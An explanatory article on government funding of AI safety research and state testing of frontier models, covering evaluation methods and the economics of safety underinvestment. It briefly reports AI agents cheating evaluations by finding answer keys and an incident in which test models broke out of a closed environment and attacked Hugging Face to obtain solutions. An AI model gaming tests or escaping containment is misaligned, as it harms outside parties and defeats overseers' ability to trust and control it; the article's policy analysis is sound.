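# Public funding of AI research and government testing of AI systems

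## What governments fund and what they test

Governments fund part of the world's research on artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 a few have also tested the most capable AI systems themselves. Both activities focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, built by a small number of private companies. The main dispute over public funding is whether these companies would pay for enough research on making their systems safe without government involvement. People also disagree about who should test what new systems can do, and what power the testers should have to act on the results.

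Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body for this work. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and described it as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). It became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 (Silicon Republic, *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus*, 2025). It moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that serves the prime minister, after a reorganisation announced in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

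The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. It was called the AI Safety Institute from 2023, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. NIST's page of the same name lists the centre's tasks, including making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry write voluntary standards.

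The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) set up the EU AI Office within the European Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology. The decision took effect on 21 February 2024. Unlike the British and American bodies, the office enforces a law, the EU's AI Act.

The US government's AI testing centre has had three names, and official documents from 2026 use two of them. The Trump administration replaced the AI Safety Institute with CAISI on 3 June 2025, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The third name, CAISSI, probably follows from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands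 AI As "Super Intelligence"*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using the name CAISSI by 12 October. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and that only Congress can change the definition in statute.

### Capability, safety and measurement

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Companies pay for most of it, and states add money when they want an industry of their own. The British government, for example, launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in domestic firms such as the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, as Raconteur reported in *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

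Safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, secure and faithful to what people intend. The AI Security Institute's listed research areas include safeguards (how well the protections built into a model prevent misuse), alignment (how reliably systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee systems that may still be somewhat misaligned).

Research on measurement develops ways to tell whether a system has these properties. It counts as safety research, but it produces tests rather than safer systems, and developers can use a good test to find out where their products fall short. NIST has moved towards this use of tests. It runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which had grown to about 280 members when NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name in 2026. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*,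 the change followed a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan for a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI". One of the consortium's six task groups works on evaluation science and measurement.

Some research is hard to classify as either capability or safety work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to identify federal grant money for research on "AI vulnerability detection". A system that finds software flaws faster is more capable, but it also helps defenders fix those flaws before attackers can exploit them. A funder who wants to pay only for safety research has to decide whether such projects qualify, and can't tell from the grant's label alone.

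Public money reaches all of this research by much the same routes:

- A grant pays a research team for work that the team has proposed; UK AISI is putting more than £15 million into grants.
- A contract buys a specified piece of work, such as a set of test tasks for delivery by a given date.
- A prize pays whoever reaches a stated goal, so the funder owes nothing for failed attempts.
- Computing time gives researchers hours on publicly owned machines, which matters because large models are expensive to run and to study.
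- A state laboratory employs the researchers itself, as UK AISI does with its technical staff of more than 100.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what others can prevent it from doing. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find security flaws in software. They write 50 short programs, plant one flaw in each, and ask the model to identify it. The model finds 20 of the flaws, a score of 40 per cent. With so few programs, this is only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 28 to 54 per cent.

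The testers now let the model run the programs and try several times, and it finds 35 flaws. The model is the same as before, but the testers have worked harder to get it to show the most it can do, which specialists call elicitation. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or weak testing, and testers can't tell which from the score alone. The British government saw this problem from the start, and UK AISI's founding paper put it on the research agenda as an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate a system. High scores can also mislead if the model has found the answer key instead of the flaw. The US centre's research blog has a piece on this kind of cheating by AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps.

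Testers can also use the 50 programs to study tendencies and safeguards. They can ask the model to repair a program and check whether it uses the flaw to open files outside its task, which shows something about how it tends to behave. To test its safeguards, they can pose as criminals and count the refusals. These tests should be kept separate from the test of ability, because a model that refuses to answer looks like one that does not know. For that reason, developers frequently give the US centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

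The set of planted flaws is a small benchmark, meaning a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Testers can use it to compare models and repeat the comparison later. In red-teaming, which has no fixed set of tasks, people or other AI systems attack the model in any way they can think of until it does something it should not. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that there is none, since the next attacker may be cleverer or more patient.

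An uplift study measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other means available. Researchers typically assign volunteers at random to work either with the model or with an alternative such as ordinary internet search, then compare the results. They need the comparison group because a model that explains a laboratory procedure perfectly gives little uplift if a textbook explains it just as well.

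A simulated cyber range is a closed network of computers that imitates the network of a company or a public agency, so an attack on it has no real victim. Testers give the model a goal, such as stealing a particular file, and watch how far it gets. The model has to complete many steps in sequence, from the first break-in to the theft. A benchmark that tests flaws one at a time cannot show whether a model can sustain an attack of that length.

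Governments differ in what they look for with these methods. UK AISI's founding paper named misuse by criminals and other malicious actors, effects on society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. The US centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and is also tasked with looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. Under the AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must themselves address risks ranging from chemical and nuclear incidents to threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

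### Before and after release

A pre-release evaluation takes place before a model is available to the public, and a post-release evaluation covers a system already available or in use. Official texts often use the terms "pre-deployment" and "post-deployment". The US centre does both under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

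When a government tests a model before release, the developer can still change the model or hold it back, but testing takes time. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary review in which the government has 30 days to examine a model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review may be too short to identify the risks.

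When a foreign developer has no agreement with the testing government, officials may be unable to test a model until it is released. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its internal parameters, and the US centre assessed it afterwards. NIST also lists an April 2026 evaluation of another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Testing such models after release is too late to stop their distribution, but the results can still inform buyers and defenders.

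Other effects appear only when people use the system. According to its founding paper, UK AISI expected to study harms to society partly through usage data and incident reports, because a laboratory test lasting a few weeks can hardly show what months of conversation with a chatbot do to a person. Governments can also test systems when they buy them. The US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement.

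### Measuring, standard-setting, auditing and licensing

Measuring an AI system is one of four things a government might do about it, and public debate often confuses them. A measurement shows how many of a set of tasks a model completed under particular conditions. It does not permit or prohibit anything. The British government wrote in 2023 that its AI Safety Institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. A company that cites a government evaluation as proof of safety is therefore claiming more than the evaluators did.

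Setting a standard means deciding how to measure something, or what result is good enough. One agency can both run tests and set standards, as in car safety. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data, and then prescribes national standards. The US centre also runs tests, but it only helps industry with voluntary standards.

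An audit examines whether a company has the controls it claims to have, whether staff follow them, and whether the records confirm this. A company with poor procedures can pass an audit and still release a dangerous model, and a company whose controls exist only on paper can release a harmless one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, largely concerns this kind of examination. Arnold & Porter describe it as a set of voluntary commitments on model controls and audits.

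Licensing makes release depend on official permission. Executive Order 14409 stops short "of formal licensing or requiring preclearance", according to the Congressional Research Service. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. A testing requirement of this type differs from licensing because it can leave the decision to release with the developer.

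The EU AI Office does not fit neatly under any one of the four categories because it combines measurement with enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to request technical documentation from makers of general-purpose models, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. None of these powers requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. A government can restrict a model without a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the US administration required Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

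### The scale in 2026

Private investment in AI runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while public evaluators work with tens of millions or less. The US centre has $10 million a year, according to ABC News, and Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million, or roughly $88 million. If private investment were only $200 billion, the two budgets together would equal about $1 for every $2,000 of it. The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom slightly more than 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

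The comparison is crude because much of the private money buys chips and data centres, and testing a model costs far less than building one. The British figure also leaves out priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. A better comparison would be with what the companies themselves spend on safety research and testing, which depends on how much of the benefit from that work they can keep.

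## Why markets may spend too little on AI safety research

A company that pays for safety research keeps only part of the benefit. Its rivals can use the results, and people who have never bought its products are safer when its systems don't fail. Economists have two terms for this. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which non-payers are hard to exclude. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. People who want governments to fund AI safety research rely on both ideas, and their argument has four premises:

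1. Safety knowledge is a public good, so the firm that produces it cannot charge everyone who uses it.
2. When an AI system fails badly, much of the harm falls on people who are neither its developer nor its customers.
3. A firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so it has no financial reason to care how far a disaster exceeds that amount.
4. A firm that spends extra time on safety loses ground to rivals that do not.

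Supporters of public funding conclude from these premises that firms spend less on safety research than would be worthwhile for society, and therefore that the state should make up the difference. Someone can accept the first conclusion and reject the second, because the case for public funding also depends on whether the money would add to total spending on safety research, whether officials would spend it well, and whether another remedy would work better.

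### Knowledge that others can use for free

Economists applied the public-good premise to research in general long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson argued that private funders spend too little on science whenever a discovery is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it. He noted in the abstract of a later essay that basic research makes later inventions possible, but nobody can predict which ones. A firm that pays for the research therefore cannot know whether it will be the one to profit.

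Kenneth Arrow, also at RAND, gave the argument its standard form in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which gives three reasons to expect a market economy to spend too little on research. First, the results are uncertain, and firms cannot fully insure against failure. Second, the inventor can claim only part of the value, because staff change jobs and any productive use of an idea reveals some of it. Third, a discovery costs the same however many people use it, so charging for it keeps out people who could have used it at no extra cost. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) explains the third reason in terms of prices, saying that society benefits most when knowledge costs almost nothing, but a firm that sold its research at that price would never recover what it spent.

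Knowledge is also hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge what it is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for free. Suppose a laboratory discovers a way to detect when a model is concealing its reasoning. To sell the method, the laboratory would have to explain it, and a competent rival could then build its own version. The laboratory could keep the method secret, but then other developers couldn't use it. Arrow expected the shortfall in spending to be worst for basic research, which is useful only as an input to other research.

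Firms may fail to fund safety research even when all of them would gain from it. Suppose a tool for finding dangerous behaviour in AI models would cost $100 million to build and be worth $30 million to each of five firms. The tool is worth building because its total value is $150 million, but a firm that built it alone would lose $70 million. If the five split the cost, each would pay $20 million and gain $10 million. Any one firm would do better still by letting the other four pay, since they would each gain $5 million even after paying $25 million. But if two firms refuse to pay, the tool won't be built, because the other three would have to pay about $33 million each for something worth $30 million to them.

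The firms in this example may well reach an agreement, since there are only five and each can see what it stands to lose. They wouldn't need one if the tool were worth $120 million to the largest firm, because that firm would build it alone and let the others benefit. The public-good premise is therefore weaker in an industry with a few very large companies than in one with hundreds of small ones. It's stronger when the benefits spread to universities, public agencies and small developers, who are hard to bring into a deal.

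### How large the gap is for research in general

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated the gap between private and social returns to research using data on listed US firms from the early 1980s to 2001. A firm's research helps other firms that work with similar technology, because they learn from it, but takes customers from firms that sell similar products. To separate these effects, the researchers measured how similar each pair of firms was in the kinds of patents they held and in the industries where they made their sales. A firm should gain from another's research if the two have similar patents but different customers, and lose if the reverse is true.

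A surge in demand can raise research spending and productivity at the same time, so a simple correlation between them would have been weak evidence that one caused the other. The study therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which change the cost of research for reasons other than such a surge. It found that the learning effect was much larger than the loss of customers, and that the gross social return to research was at least twice the private return.

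Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2015 and 1,985 firms instead of 705. They estimate that an additional dollar of research returns 58 per cent to society and 14 per cent to the firm that pays for it, a ratio of about four to one. They call this a rough welfare analysis. They also point out that the economy might have had too much research if firms had mostly used it to take customers from one another.

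Neither estimate is about AI safety. Both rest on data about firms, so they leave out the benefit of preventing disasters, and the ratio for safety research could therefore be higher. It could also be lower for work that mainly improves one company's own product. The figures are good evidence that firms in general capture less than half the value of their research, but a government can't use them to work out how underfunded a particular field is.

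### What companies already do

If safety research is a public good, companies can be expected to do some of it, but too little. This is consistent with the fact that AI companies pay for safety research and publish much of it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that free preprints and open-source code have historically been the norm in the field. Publishing gives rivals safety knowledge for free, but a company may still publish to attract researchers or to reassure customers and governments, and it has a reason to continue as long as those benefits exceed the cost.

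Companies also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses the possibility of an "AI Three Mile Island", an accident named after the 1979 American nuclear accident that would damage the whole industry and not only the company at fault. Each developer therefore has some reason to want its rivals to be safe. This does not solve the problem, because every company benefits from the industry's good reputation whether or not it has helped to protect it.

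A more serious difficulty is that some safety research makes products better. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so companies have a commercial reason to study reliability. Blomquist and colleagues call the wider problem the "safety-capability paradox". They list technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for overseeing systems at scale among the work closely tied to capability. They think other work can be separated from it, such as monitoring tools, testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and procedures for responding to incidents.

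Companies are most likely to neglect safety research that does not improve their products, so public money should make the most difference there. When a government funds safety research that does improve products, it may speed up the development it hoped to make safer. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe capability advances as safety progress.

### Harm to outsiders

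According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Someone who loses a little money to a fraud that AI made more convincing will rarely discover which model the criminal used, let alone sue its developer.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to try to get the test's solutions. The incident is a clear case of an externality, since one company ran the test and another, which had no part in that decision, was attacked. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the incident to argue that Congress should pay for research on reliable AI. It attributes the shortage of such research to both commercial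 pressure and the difficulty of the science. The incident does not show how much research would have prevented the attack.

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that companies in a hurry can neglect protection against serious risks, even though untrustworthy models drive away individuals and institutions that want dependable products. The article supports a permanent public testing agency.

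Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines how far commercial pressure goes in a mathematical model. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses business or pays a penalty. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over fees. Each agency next decides whether to add training of its own, and finally they compete for customers. The cost of serving each customer is

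*c = a + b / n^β*

where *n* is the amount of data used for safety training, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of errors, and *β* describes how quickly training removes them. Each additional batch of data therefore helps less than the one before.

Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and takes business from the others, which benefits that agency but doesn't add to the group's profits. But the provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of what its work saves the agencies. If extra training would cost $6 million and save the agencies $10 million, and bargaining gave the provider half of the savings, it would receive only $5 million and so would not do the training.

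Tsoy's result is theoretical, with no data on real companies, and it covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. It still corrects the simple version of the argument by showing that customers can create strong pressure for safety when they bear the losses from errors themselves, and that even then the company that builds the underlying model can invest too little in safety. Trout's survey of the insurance literature similarly finds that market forces already discipline firms fairly well for small risks and for accidents that hurt their own customers, but do much less about catastrophes that hurt other people.

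### What a firm can lose

Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. If a disaster bankrupts a company, its owners normally lose no more than they have invested, however great the harm.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $5 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage points. On average it prevents $5 billion of harm (0.001 × $5 trillion), so society gains $3 billion after paying for it. But a firm worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion in the disaster, so the precaution is worth at most $0.5 billion to its owners (0.001 × $500 billion). If they care only about money, they won't spend the $2 billion.

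More generally, if a precaution lowers the probability of a harm *H* by *p*, society gains *p × H*, and a firm worth *W* gains *p* times the smaller of *H* and *W*. A firm would need to be worth $2 trillion to break even on the precaution in the example. For a harm of $300 billion, the firm worth $500 billion has the same incentive as society if the courts make it pay in full. Limited liability therefore explains why firms might neglect catastrophes, but not why they would be careless about ordinary errors.

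In practice the incentive can be weaker than the formula implies. Courts may be unable to trace the harm to the firm. The firm may also expect the government to rescue it, which Trout includes in what economists call "charity hazard". He adds that founders of young companies tend to be optimistic, and that an overconfident founder will underestimate both the risk and the cost.

The calculation leaves out some motives for spending more. Executives and their families would have to live through a global disaster like everyone else, and many of them care about more than their shares. Still, a chief executive who wants to spend $2 billion for a return of $0.5 billion needs investors who agree and competitors who do not take advantage.

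### What rivalry does to safety spending

A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a trade-off between speed and safety. It notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. Trout describes firms as racing for market share to survive, and expects this to distort how they divide their research budgets.

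States can face the same problem. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A government may hesitate to invest in safety if it fears that a strategic competitor will invest in offensive systems or economic advantage instead.

Competition can improve safety, as the travel agencies in Tsoy's model show. This happens when buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one and suffer if they choose badly. But if buyers cannot see the danger, or it falls on others, competition makes safety worse because a careful firm is delayed and gains no extra sales.

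Reducing competition would not reliably fix the problem either. Arrow found that a monopolist has less reason to invent than an inventor who sells to a competitive industry, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. A monopolist that makes $10 million a year, and would make $15 million with a new cost-saving method, gains only $5 million a year from inventing it. If the saving is large enough, an inventor selling to a competitive industry could collect the whole $15 million a year in royalties.

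Competition between AI companies is also a weaker reason for research grants than those who cite it tend to assume. Even if a grant pays for the research, a company still loses time to its rivals when it delays a release to apply the results. Rules that bind every competitor, or an agreement among them, would address that problem more directly.

### Liability, insurance and tax

If the trouble is that firms do not pay for the harm they cause, a government could make them pay, most directly through stricter liability, and leave the research to them. Firms would then be willing to spend more on safety research. Suppose greater exposure to lawsuits raised the value of the tool that costs $100 million to build from $30 million to $110 million for each firm. Any of the five would then find it worth building alone, though each would still prefer to wait for another to do it. But a firm cannot pay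 more than it has, so liability fails in the cases where the harm is greatest.

Compulsory insurance can raise that limit. If the law required the firm worth $500 billion to insure against a further $1.5 trillion of damage, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the $2 billion precaution would reduce the premium by $1.5 billion. The owners already stood to gain $0.5 billion from the precaution, so their total gain would just cover its cost.

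Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people with cover have less reason to be careful. Arrow's example was fire insurance, which weakens the motive to prevent fires. Trout asks when insurers do enough to offset this. They can inspect their clients, charge more for dangerous behaviour, refuse cover and develop safer techniques. For frontier AI, he recommends compulsory cover limited to catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialised mutual, which is an insurer owned by the firms it covers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that belongs to the developer alone. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but states that it did not fund the research.

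A mutual could solve part of the public-good problem. If it covered all five firms in the earlier example and the tool's benefits took the form of lower claims, it would gain $150 million from a tool that cost $100 million, so it would build it. But the mutual would have to be able to price a type of disaster that has never happened and have enough capital to pay claims if one did. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the government intervenes.

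A tax on risk would avoid the bankruptcy problem because the firm would pay before any disaster. In the $5 trillion example, the owners ignore $4.5 trillion of the possible harm. A tax equal to the probability of disaster times that amount would fall by $4.5 billion if the firm took the precaution, so the firm would take it. But the state would have to measure the probability well enough to tax it, and no current test of an AI model can detect a one-in-a-thousand change in the chance of a catastrophe. A tax break for safety work needs no such estimate, but tax inspectors would have to decide which research counts as safety, and companies would have a reason to relabel their capability work. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal and Arbel, 2024), which is on Trout's list of market-based proposals, discusses tax policy for AI safety.

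Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, name stronger property rights as the main alternative to direct subsidies. A patent would let a developer charge rivals for a safety technique and so recover its costs. But the patent would also discourage some rivals from using the technique, which defeats the purpose when an accident at any of them could hurt the public. Nelson has a related worry about patents on scientific findings. He assumed in 1959 that nobody could obtain them, but in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006) he admits that he was wrong and describes patent holders who have used them to keep competing researchers out.

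These remedies mostly address the harm to outsiders and the limit on losses. They give firms a reason to want safety knowledge, while public research makes that knowledge available to all of them, so a government could sensibly use both. If a government relied on grants alone, developers would have free knowledge but little financial reason to apply it.

### Whether public money would add to the total

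Government spending on safety research may displace private spending. If four of the five firms were about to sign a deal to build the $100 million tool and the government announced that it would build it instead, the firms would keep their money and the public programme would add nothing to the total amount of research. If the firms had been unable to agree, the programme would add the full $100 million. The effect of a grant therefore depends on what companies would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

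Specialist researchers are scarce, so a public programme may displace private research by hiring them away from companies, or raise their pay without producing much more research. Blomquist and colleagues also fear that describing AI safety as a global public good could discourage companies from investing, because others would expect them to pay for the research and share the results.

Evidence from other fields is mildly reassuring. Lucking and colleagues report that the many studies of research subsidies have generally found positive effects. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment, but it does not give its evidence. An important difference from AI safety is that companies can patent and sell drugs that grow out of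 public research. Public funding should be least likely to displace private spending on basic research and on safety work that does not improve products, because companies have the least reason to pay for either.

### Whether governments would do better

Even if a market falls short of an ideal, a government would not necessarily come closer to it. The libertarian Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* argues that state control makes science political. It cites John R. Baker's account that Soviet scientists trained before the revolution continued to do well until central planning reached science in 1932.

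The Soviet case is a poor guide to a grant programme in a country where companies and universities also choose their own projects. But politics can affect research even without central planning. Researchers who depend on public money have reason to notice signals such as the removal of "safety" from the name of NIST's consortium.

Arrow supported public funding, but he thought officials would find it hard to decide how much to spend and to make sure that researchers used the money efficiently. He thought they could at best estimate future returns from past ones, which is hard in a field as new as AI safety. He also reported his colleague Charles Hitch's view that governments avoid risky research and centralise decisions too much.

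Arrow proposed changing how governments fund research. When a field is new, nobody knows which approach will succeed, so he favoured starting many different projects and dropping the less promising ones as results came in. He suggested contracts with individuals as well as firms, and research institutes funded by industry, government and philanthropy. He also noted that researchers have some reason to perform well if their record affects the next contract.

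Nelson came to think that economists were wrong to treat public research only as a response to market failure, because this explains one institution by the faults of another. Universities and public laboratories have their own strengths, notably that they are more likely to make their findings fully public. On this view, a government should ask which institution is best at each kind of work. For example, a company has access to its newest models and knows how it built them, while a university can publish a result that embarrasses a developer.

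### When the benefit crosses borders

Even a competent government has a reason to spend too little, because most of the people who benefit may live elsewhere. If one country would suffer a quarter of the $5 trillion harm, the $2 billion precaution is worth only $1.25 billion to it, and a government that counted only its own citizens would not pay for it. A country that would suffer half the harm would gain $2.5 billion and could justify paying alone. Blomquist and colleagues call states a "privileged group" if they have enough resources and enough to gain to provide a public good regardless of what others do.

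How much cooperation is necessary depends on the type of safety work. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- A "single best-shot" good needs one success that everyone can use, such as a new method of proving that software behaves as intended. One rich country could fund it.
- A "weakest link" good is only as strong as its least careful provider. If an unsafe system in any country can harm all of them, another grant to a leading laboratory does little, and the money may do more good where basic monitoring is missing.
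- An "aggregate effort" good grows with everyone's contribution. Shared standards for safety assessment are an example, and they also need broad participation so that developers cannot simply move to a country with weaker rules.

Describing AI safety as a public good also has a political drawback. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most capable systems can more easily avoid their share of it. Blomquist and colleagues therefore suggest building on national and regional arrangements first, which would keep it clear who is responsible for what. They point to nuclear safety, which began mainly with national regulation and only later contributed to international standards.

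## How much public spending would be justified

Even if companies spend too little on safety research, a government still has to decide how much to add. It can't base the amount on accident statistics, as a transport ministry can with road safety, because the worst accidents that AI might cause have never happened. It can instead use break-even analysis, which works out how much good a programme would have to do to repay its cost. It can also model the best amount to spend, but this takes more assumptions.

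### Break-even analysis

Suppose a government spends $10 billion on safety research, and the results prevent 5 per cent of one year's losses from AI failures and misuse. The programme repays its cost if those losses would otherwise have exceeded $200 billion, because 5 per cent of $200 billion is $10 billion. In general, a programme that costs *C* and prevents a share *f* of the losses breaks even when the losses *L* reach

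*L = C / f*

An official who uses this formula only has to judge whether the losses are likely to be above or below $200 billion, which is about two-thirds of 1 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP).

She does need a good estimate of *f*. If the research prevents 0.5 per cent of losses instead of 5 per cent, the losses must exceed $2 trillion, or nearly 7 per cent of GDP, to justify the spending. Few experts could say with confidence whether 0.5 or 5 per cent is closer to the truth. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that the research is poor. A programme with a one-in-ten chance of preventing 5 per cent of losses, and no effect otherwise, prevents 0.5 per cent on average.

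| Cost of programme | Break-even losses if it prevents 5% | If it prevents 1% | If it prevents 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| $10 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |
| $30 billion | $600 billion | $3 trillion | $6 trillion |

These thresholds count only one year of benefits. If the results of the $10 billion programme stayed useful for five years and prevented 5 per cent of losses each year, it would break even at annual losses of $40 billion, ignoring the usual discount for later benefits. Research can also make AI more useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* argues that unreliable systems create risks and reduce beneficial uses. If better reliability added beneficial uses worth $2 billion, prevented losses would have to cover only the other $8 billion, and the one-year threshold would fall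 from $200 billion to $160 billion.

Suppose companies respond to the programme by cutting $5 billion from their own, equally useful research. Total research then rises by only half as much, and the increase prevents only 2.5 per cent of losses, so the government breaks even only if losses would otherwise reach $400 billion. Society as a whole still breaks even at $200 billion, because the companies can spend the $5 billion they saved on something else.

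The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, applied the method to a large federal programme in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026). According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a Dutch-language discussion page about the study, RAND examined whether the programme would be worthwhile under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. This method can show which assumptions would make a programme worth its cost, but analysts need other evidence to tell whether those assumptions are true.

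### How large the losses might be

Brian Jackson and David Frelinger took a similar approach in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (RAND, October 2025). They asked what would have to be true for different ways of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to be worth their cost. Jackson recounts in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that they used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to draw up plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

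None of these incidents would be a national catastrophe, but together they could be very expensive. Losses would reach the $200 billion threshold if 200 incidents costing $1 billion each, or 200,000 costing $1 million each, happened in one year. The incidents Jackson lists from recent news, such as AI agents that leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code, are at the lower end of the cost scale, so the case for the $10 billion programme depends on future losses.

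Jackson expects accidents to become a permanent part of life as firms connect AI agents to already complicated systems. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems, however good the safety devices are. If Perrow's argument holds for AI, losses will be higher, which strengthens the case for research, but research will prevent a smaller share of those losses.

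Jackson recommends putting more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand incidents and recover from them. Spending on backups and emergency plans also reduces losses, possibly more cheaply than research does. A programme that breaks even is better than nothing, but a government could still have a better use for the money.

Counting more kinds of harm as losses increases *L*, but it increases the programme's benefit only if the programme prevents some of the added harm. Jackson includes economic upheaval from lost jobs among the possible costs of AI. Suppose an analyst adds $200 billion of such costs to $200 billion of losses from accidents and misuse. The total doubles, but research on reliability does not save those jobs, so the share of losses it prevents falls from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and the benefit remains $10 billion. Keeping the share at 5 per cent would overstate the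 benefit as $20 billion.

### Jones's model of existential risk

The calculation changes if AI might kill everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) works out how much it would be worth paying to make that less likely. He starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, around $10 million.

Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, a newsletter article about Jones's work, introduces the idea with airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. Suppose an airbag costs $500 and lowers the buyer's chance of dying in a crash by one in 20,000. Then 20,000 buyers together pay $10 million to save one life on average. The $10 million is the combined price of many small reductions in risk, and using it doesn't require assuming that anyone would accept that sum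 in exchange for certain death.

Jones applies this value to a 1 per cent risk of death. Avoiding the risk is worth $100,000 to each person (0.01 × $10 million), which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, that is about 5 per cent of GDP a year. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, rather than all of it, the justified amount would fall to about 0.5 per cent of GDP, or roughly $150 billion a year.

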